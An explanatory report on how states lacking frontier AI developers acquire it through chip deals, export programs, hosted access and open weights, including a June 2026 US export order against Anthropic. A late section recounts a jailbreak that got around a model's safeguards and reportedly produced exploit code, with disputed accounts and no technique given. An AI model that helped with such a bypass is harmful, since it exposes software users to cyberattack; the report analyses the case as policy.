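# How states without frontier AI developers acquire advanced AI

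## Which states lack frontier AI and what they can acquire

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked ones, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker of national AI projects run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Those two countries are the producer states. Every other country is an importing state, which hosts no frontier developer and gets advanced AI from abroad. It can buy a subscription, make a deal with a producer government, rent computing power, download a published model, hire people who know how to build one, or steal a model. These routes differ considerably in how much capability they give a state and how easily others can block them.

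### Models, weights and chips

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions, and then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both training and inference require specialised chips, which supply computing power, usually called compute. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI.

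Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster of chips weeks or months, but running one copy of the finished model takes only a small fraction of that hardware. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore guard the weights of their best models and sell hosted access instead. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the model stays on the supplier's servers. Other developers, including Meta, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba and Moonshot, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

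### The cost of training at the frontier

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Its estimates come from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that measures what goes into AI development. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training cost grows 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. Poleg's figures imply slower growth in cost, since a tenfold rise in a little over three years is only about a doubling each year. Both growth rates are uncertain because developers disclose little about their recent runs, but both are much faster than the growth of government budgets.

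Even the larger figure understates the cost of entry. Epoch AI's cost estimates include only electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life that a run uses up. A state starting from nothing has to buy the whole cluster, or find someone willing to rent it one, and pay for the failed experiments and trial runs that come before the final one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. They found a similar pattern at two far smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Final runs took about 23 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year, and about 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Followers should be able to spend a larger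 share on final runs, because they can skip much of the exploration by copying what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

The hardware has grown to match. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. It held 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By November 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a standard unit, and the largest sites were approaching a gigawatt. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that it costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run.

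One such site would not be enough to match the leaders. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had access to 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By contrast, CNAS finds that outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed public investment in national AI projects rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. That is around one per cent of the price of a single gigawatt data centre.

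Staff are a separate obstacle, and money only partly removes it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that research staff account for between a quarter and a half of development costs. They argue that a state with little existing capability has no such workforce at home and cannot hire one at national scale. They acknowledge, however, that any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheaper to reach, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's.

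### Who holds the compute

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving under a fifth for all other countries. Many writers, including CNAS, put the two countries' combined share at 90 per cent. That figure comes from a May 2025 count in which Epoch AI attributed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters to the United States and 15 per cent to China. The newer estimate instead tracks chips through customs records and Chinese production figures, so its lower total does not necessarily mean that the two countries' share has fallen.

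The location of compute also does not always show who controls it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they keep some of it abroad. Oracle, for example, operates the cloud in Abu Dhabi that is meant to support the emirate's government. However, the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at that date, so an importing state with money could in principle bid for time on some of the rest.

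### France, Canada and China

Whether a country hosts a frontier developer depends on how "frontier" is defined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It classifies a country as having no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, train and release their own general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold.

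This test is sensible for 2026 but will soon be outdated. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a French or Canadian company could pass 10^26 operations and still be far behind the leaders. A single threshold also doesn't show that France supplies AI as well as importing it. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Mistral's models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common starting point for national models, after Meta's Llama. France and Canada count here as importing states with unusually strong developers.

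China is a producer state, with several companies at or near the frontier, but it is badly short of advanced chips, in large part because American export controls require a government licence to sell them to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggling fills part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That figure is a median, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

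The shortage has pushed Chinese firms toward methods that an importing state might also use. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. Much of the best evidence on renting and copying therefore comes from China. But these firms already employ people who can train a frontier-class model, and a state without such people should expect to get less from the same rented chips or copied answers.

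### Four levels of acquisition

A state can "have AI" at four levels, from a ministry's chatbot subscription to a national laboratory. The costs given for the two middle levels are order-of-magnitude estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Level | What the state needs | Rough cost | What outsiders can still cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model | An internet connection and an account | Fees according to use | Everything, at once |
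| Running a copy | The weights, chips, electricity and operating staff | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services | New chips and newer models |
| Adapting a copy | All of that, plus local data and engineers who can train models | Single-digit millions of dollars per model, beyond the cost of running it | New chips and newer base models |
| Training a comparable model | Clusters on the leaders' scale, a research workforce and training data | Billions of dollars a year | New chips and any rented compute |

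A state that only uses a model keeps nothing when access ends, and access can end within days. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July.

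A state is in a much stronger position if it runs its own copy of a model, because nobody can recall a file it has downloaded. The supplier can still refuse to release the next version, so that the copy slowly goes out of date, and a producer government can stop the sale of replacement chips. If the chips belong to a foreign cloud company, that company can shut off the copy even though the state has the weights. A state may also license a closed model to run on its own machines, in which case what happens if relations worsen depends on the contract.

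Engineers adapt a copy of a model by training it further on a smaller body of data, often in a national language or from a field such as law or medicine. The state keeps the adapted model, but its general ability still comes mostly from the base model that someone else trained. When a better base model appears, the engineers have to do the work again.

The fourth level requires a model comparable to those at the frontier. By June 2026 CNAS had counted 21 national projects that train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. These states no longer depend on a foreign base model, but they have not reached the fourth level. A state that reached it would own its model outright but would need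 new chips every year to stay there. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chipmaking.

States do not have to move through the levels in order, and a higher level is not always better for the user. The most capable models are mostly available only as a hosted service. A government that wants a model nobody else can switch off will usually have to accept a weaker one, and it may make sense to pay for the hosted service as well.

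### What importing states are building

Governments describe most of their efforts in this area as "sovereign AI", a phrase that can mean control over data, chips or a model, or very little control over anything. The best count of these efforts is CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, first published in April 2026. The index includes only projects outside the United States and China that have material government support, an explicit aim of national interest, and a real investment in compute, models or data. Where budgets are public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Compute must be located in the country or region it serves. The index excludes contracts that only buy off-the-shelf commercial AI, so it provides almost no information about the first of the four levels, the easiest to reach.

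By June 2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries. Infrastructure made up 59 per cent of them, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Disclosed investment is far more concentrated than the projects, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of it. The investment totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they are a poor measure of what exists.

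About 70 per cent of projects in the April edition had at least one foreign partner, which fell to 63 per cent in the June data. In both, four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner had an American one. CNAS counts as a partner any company whose technology the project critically depends on, even if the two have never signed an agreement, so a government that buys Nvidia chips for its cluster or fine-tunes Llama has a foreign partner.

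The remaining 37 per cent of projects have no *disclosed* foreign partner, but they are not necessarily independent, because some have not yet named their suppliers. For Spain's planned 1HealthAI supercomputer, for instance, the index lists only Spanish and EU partners and gives the chips as "Not specified". CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national compute project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. Nvidia alone supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index.

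## Government deals for chips and data centres

Nvidia can sell its best chips freely in much of the world, but since 2023 the United States has required an export licence for sales of these chips to some countries, including the Gulf monarchies. Governments there have therefore had to bargain with the US government as well as with Nvidia. In the resulting deals, they offer money and political alignment in return for permission to import chips in bulk.

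### The terms of a deal

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 of these are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

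Such deals tend to begin with a broad political agreement between the two governments, in which the importing state promises to invest in the United States and to provide land, energy and money for data centres at home. Qatar, for example, agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership that the US Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more. The companies involved then need licences from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

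The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches conditions to the export licences. For Qatar, they cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are, and BIS monitors compliance after the chips arrive. Such conditions serve mainly to prevent theft and diversion to China. The Commerce Department mentions no conditions on how anyone tests or uses a model.

The host state controls only part of the hardware in such a deal. QAI can run any model on its own 100,000 chips if it can get the weights, but the announcement includes no promise of weights. The other two-thirds of the chips will be in Qatar but under American control. Commerce mentions no priority for Qatari users, so Qatar may have to buy time in those data centres on the same terms as customers elsewhere.

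### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to turn this kind of bargain into a general system. It drew inspiration from a 2024 agreement that allowed Microsoft to sell advanced AI technology to the United Arab Emirates, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA. In return, G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

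In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were effectively barred from buying advanced chips. All other countries fell into the middle tier, including the Gulf states and some NATO members, such as Poland and Estonia. A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, or twice that if it signed a technology-security agreement with the United States. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and data-centre companies that passed a security review had separate, larger allowances.

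The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a closed model if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted most transfers to companies based in the United States or the 18 allies. A middle-tier state with enough chips would therefore still have needed American permission to run its own copy of a closed frontier model.

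In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage in deals with individual countries. They recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips to win concessions from "swing states" that lean toward neither Washington nor Beijing.

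The Trump administration dropped the rule's country tiers but kept the leverage that export controls gave it. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the administration announced plans to rescind it, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Officials argued that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets toward Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The country caps and the control on model weights never took effect. In June 2026, Commerce restricted Anthropic's best models through an order to that company alone.

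But the older licence requirement for the Gulf remained. Gulf governments now had no fixed allowance or conditions, so the White House could set the terms of each deal.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has gone furthest with such deals. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the UAE and the United States agreed a framework for AI cooperation. It includes a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest of its kind outside the United States, and matching Emirati investment in American infrastructure, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*. G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to operate most of it. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

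Licences came much more slowly than the announcements suggested. Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States* reported plans for the UAE to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The first approval under the framework, for several billion dollars' worth of chips, came in October 2025, after the UAE committed to invest a similar amount in the United States (investingLive, *US approves Nvidia AI chip sales to UAE*, 2025). In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

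G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that ratio, the whole campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, and G42's licence covered about 2 per cent of those. A hundred megawatts is about a twentieth of the compute capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size.

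The delay was partly due to bargaining over money, as Commerce reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The other obstacle was concern about China. Members of Congress repeated intelligence agencies' warnings about Emirati relations with Beijing, and G42 reportedly had ties to Huawei. KSL reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were present in the UAE, and that a source had told Reuters of organised chip smuggling to China from several countries, including the UAE.

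On 10 July 2026 BIS largely removed these obstacles when it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export-control category made up mostly of long-standing American allies. The Emirati government and certain companies can now receive AI chips and servers without a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). These companies include G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

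The rule frees G42 from licensing but not Emirati companies without approval, and accounts of it differ in which part they emphasise. Just Security concludes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) emphasises that only approved entities get this access, and *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) also notes "some limitations". Even MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has only a promise that BIS will "favorably review" applications involving it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

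Washington gave up considerable control over how G42 uses its chips. Earlier licences had limited Chinese users' remote access to Emirati data centres, and Just Security notes that those limits ended with the licences. Any restriction on Chinese customers now has to come from elsewhere in American law. But the United States can still change the list of approved companies or the UAE's status. It also has authority over the American companies that design the chips, run data centres on the campus and own the leading closed models. A new administration could use these powers if relations worsened.

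Sources disagree about what the UAE gave in return for its new status. BIS cites Emirati support in the war with Iran, a commitment to prevent diversion of American technology and a renewed promise of matching investment. Just Security finds no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. That would give Washington more oversight and leave the UAE with less control over its national AI company.

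The deals also overlap with the private business of President Trump's family. Before the November 2025 approval, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. MGX used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Just Security suggests that these ties may have helped the UAE, but the order of events does not prove that they did.

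Permission to import chips also does not guarantee working data centres. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in March and were still offline in August. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in non-computing construction costs and a modest annual insurance premium would push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Satellite images nevertheless suggested that work on Stargate UAE was continuing.

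### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, began with ambitions similar to G42's but has not received the same privileges. It had advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years, about 17 times its November 2025 allowance. At least some Blackwell chips arrived that December, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war.

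The July 2026 rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over both. Qatar's deal in November kept both a numerical limit and security conditions, so licence-free access is not yet the standard for the region.

### The American exports program

Gulf governments negotiate their own deals, but the Trump administration also wants American companies to offer ready-made packages to any friendly government. Executive Order 14320, of 23 July 2025, is meant to get American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide, according to George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025). The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gave the Commerce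 Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Commerce has since rebranded the program, replacing "AI" in its name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", but it covers ordinary commercial AI.

Groups of companies apply together as consortia, and each must offer a "full stack" of five layers:

- chips, servers, cloud services and related hardware
- systems for preparing and labelling data
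- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for fields such as health care, finance or government

Buyers can choose which layers to take. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and American owners should normally hold at least 51 per cent of the entity that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, unless the model is Chinese. Chinese companies cannot take part, even as subcontractors.

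In special cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. A French package, for example, could in principle run on Mistral's models, although an American company would still have to lead the consortium.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the US Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports that selection brings access to government support but not an export contract. American diplomats and trade officials present the chosen packages to foreign governments. The consortia also get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals to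 federal lenders, but they are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. *Promoting the Stack*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, lists the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation among the agencies that can help with deals.

How much control a buyer gains depends on the package. One of the 33 comes from Salesforce, an American business-software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a combination of Salesforce's cloud, its data-management software and AI agents that run on Salesforce's or other companies' models. A ministry that bought it as a hosted service would have all five layers but still be at the first of the four levels of acquisition, because Salesforce could switch the service off.

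### Pax Silica and OpenAI for Countries

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* presents it as a companion to the exports program. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026.

The United States and nine partners have since signed a further declaration in San Francisco, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Its plans include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but it is unclear how the partners would finance and monitor these commitments. Membership in Pax Silica may improve a state's standing with the US government, but it does not in itself entitle the state to chips.

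OpenAI announced its own program, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025, in coordination with the US government. It offered to help partner governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and fund start-ups. In return, partners would share the cost and invest in OpenAI's wider Stargate network of data centres. Stargate UAE was the first project. The partner gets computing capacity on its own territory, which can make it easier to keep data under local law, but OpenAI keeps the weights of its closed models.

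### What China offers

The Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei market their own package, "AI in a box", which they say combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). Such packages suit buyers who lack the staff to assemble a system themselves. In Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil write that China is moving fast in Southeast Asian and Latin American markets. They expect it to make up for weaker chips with other digital infrastructure and state backing that American companies struggle to match.

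China's own shortage of advanced chips limits how many it can offer other governments. In the most prominent attempt at a government purchase, a Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Chinese companies can export models far more easily, because a foreign government can download open weights without using up any of China's chips.

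### Do exports bind the buyer?

Supporters of the American program say that early sales create lasting ties. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that relationships with a supplier deepen over time and switching becomes more expensive. Assumptions about governance that engineers build into the first system also tend to outlast the original contract. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, also favours exporting American compute, though not to China.

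Winter-Levy and Tawil accept much of this reasoning. They warn that AI could follow the pattern of 5G mobile networks, with Chinese equipment embedded in critical systems across the developing world. But they complain that the program may mostly be credited with sales American companies would have made anyway. The first project marketed under its name was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally with a strong technology industry and existing American suppliers. They argue that Commerce should test for additionality, meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. An applicant would have to identify the obstacle blocking a particular deal and explain how the government could remove it.

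The criticism was largely justified when they made it in May 2026, before Commerce had chosen any consortia, although Commerce's call for proposals did partly address the issue. It gives more weight to markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But it also allows Commerce to approve a package for any foreign market without a named buyer, so officials may have no particular deal to apply this test to. The second phase, which opened on 30 November, should make this easier. Companies can now apply for support for a single deal and offer only the layers it requires, which is close to what Winter-Levy and Tawil had recommended.

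They also identify a problem that better selection rules cannot solve. Deals that need government help to go ahead are the most likely to fail commercially, and the governments most worth winning over often want to keep their options open. The UAE is one such government. MGX recently increased its investment in a data centre near Paris whose main customer is Mistral, which Just Security reads as a sign of interest in alternatives to both American and Chinese technology.

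States can sometimes afford to switch suppliers. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, but moved it to a French supplier after years of controversy over possible American access to the data. US government branding may provoke the same resistance elsewhere, because it makes dependence on Washington more visible.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave importing states another reason for caution. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from it that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper by the Washington think tank IFP, recommends easing such worries by placing hardware in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data from the operator while the chips process it. These measures could reassure a government that fears American access to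 its data, but they would not protect it against a halt in chip sales or an order to switch off a hosted model.

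## Using frontier models that run on foreign servers

A chip deal can take years to produce a working data centre, but a ministry can open an account with an American AI company and use a frontier model the same day. The weights stay on the company's servers and the ministry only sends questions and receives answers, so it needs no chips and pays only for what it uses. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the best model it sold to the general public in late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. At these prices, a 1,000-token summary of a 10,000-token report costs 12 cents.

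The supplier can also filter, record, limit or end a customer's use. With Fable 5, an earlier version, Anthropic used automated filters to block requests that might help with a cyberattack. It kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the filters, and it capped how much subscribers could use the model. A developer has none of these powers over a model that a customer has downloaded. These powers make hosted access the easiest kind to police, but also the easiest for the supplier or its government to withdraw.

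### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strict filters and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

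Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running. Customers had no warning and usually no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their operations stopped mid-task.

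On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, could now use the model. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, and only for American organisations.

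Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached terms, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. It separately promised to give government evaluators early access to major new models and to set aside staff and computing power for their tests.

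The published terms do not protect foreign customers. They include no notice period or exemption for allies, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards.

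*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable help with a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

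Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argues that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a general policy of recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. According to CEPA, Anthropic also says it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lends some support to one point in the government's account, citing a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

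Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result. Anthropic privately showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

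These results support Anthropic's view that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, although most of them come from the company itself. Anthropic's first statement also left out that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The company disclosed this only on 30 June. The public case for the government consists mostly of Sacks's description.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Foreign customers would have lost access regardless of which side was right.

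### Whether remote use is an export

American export law covers goods, software and certain technical information, which the regulations call "technology". It is much less clear that the law covers a foreigner typing questions into a model in an American data centre. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things the government might have been trying to control.

Model weights fit US export law best, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because the law treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

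The regulations are harder to apply to the model's answers. They define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for building a cyberattack tool, but most answers contain no such information. Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

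The weakest basis is a control on access itself. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order, before its legal basis was public, and found the government's authority at least plausible on its face. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), written with access to the legal grounds given in the letter, is more sceptical. In the letter, Commerce treated remote access as a "release" of technology. It relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule against diverting items to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.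 The law firm accepts that the government had some factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for applying such a rule to every foreigner in every country. Commerce also still has three advisory opinions on its website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce has withdrawn the order, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal. The legal doubts gave importing states no practical protection, because Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

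### Project Glasswing and access for allies

Most governments could not have bought Mythos even without the order. Anthropic distributes it through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations search their software for flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. The programme began in early April 2026, when about 50 partners received a version called Claude Mythos Preview. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

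On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose them after weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. The new organisations included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times story relayed by 9to5Mac (2026).

Allied governments got access at very different times. Britain was initially one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos, and its AI Security Institute also tested Fable's safeguards before launch. The European Union negotiated for weeks. Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, but the export order ended the offer days later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

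The cut-off was also uneven. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a week after the order, some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access. After Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5. By 10 September, about three months after the original offer, ENISA was testing the model (The New Indian Express, 2026, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*).

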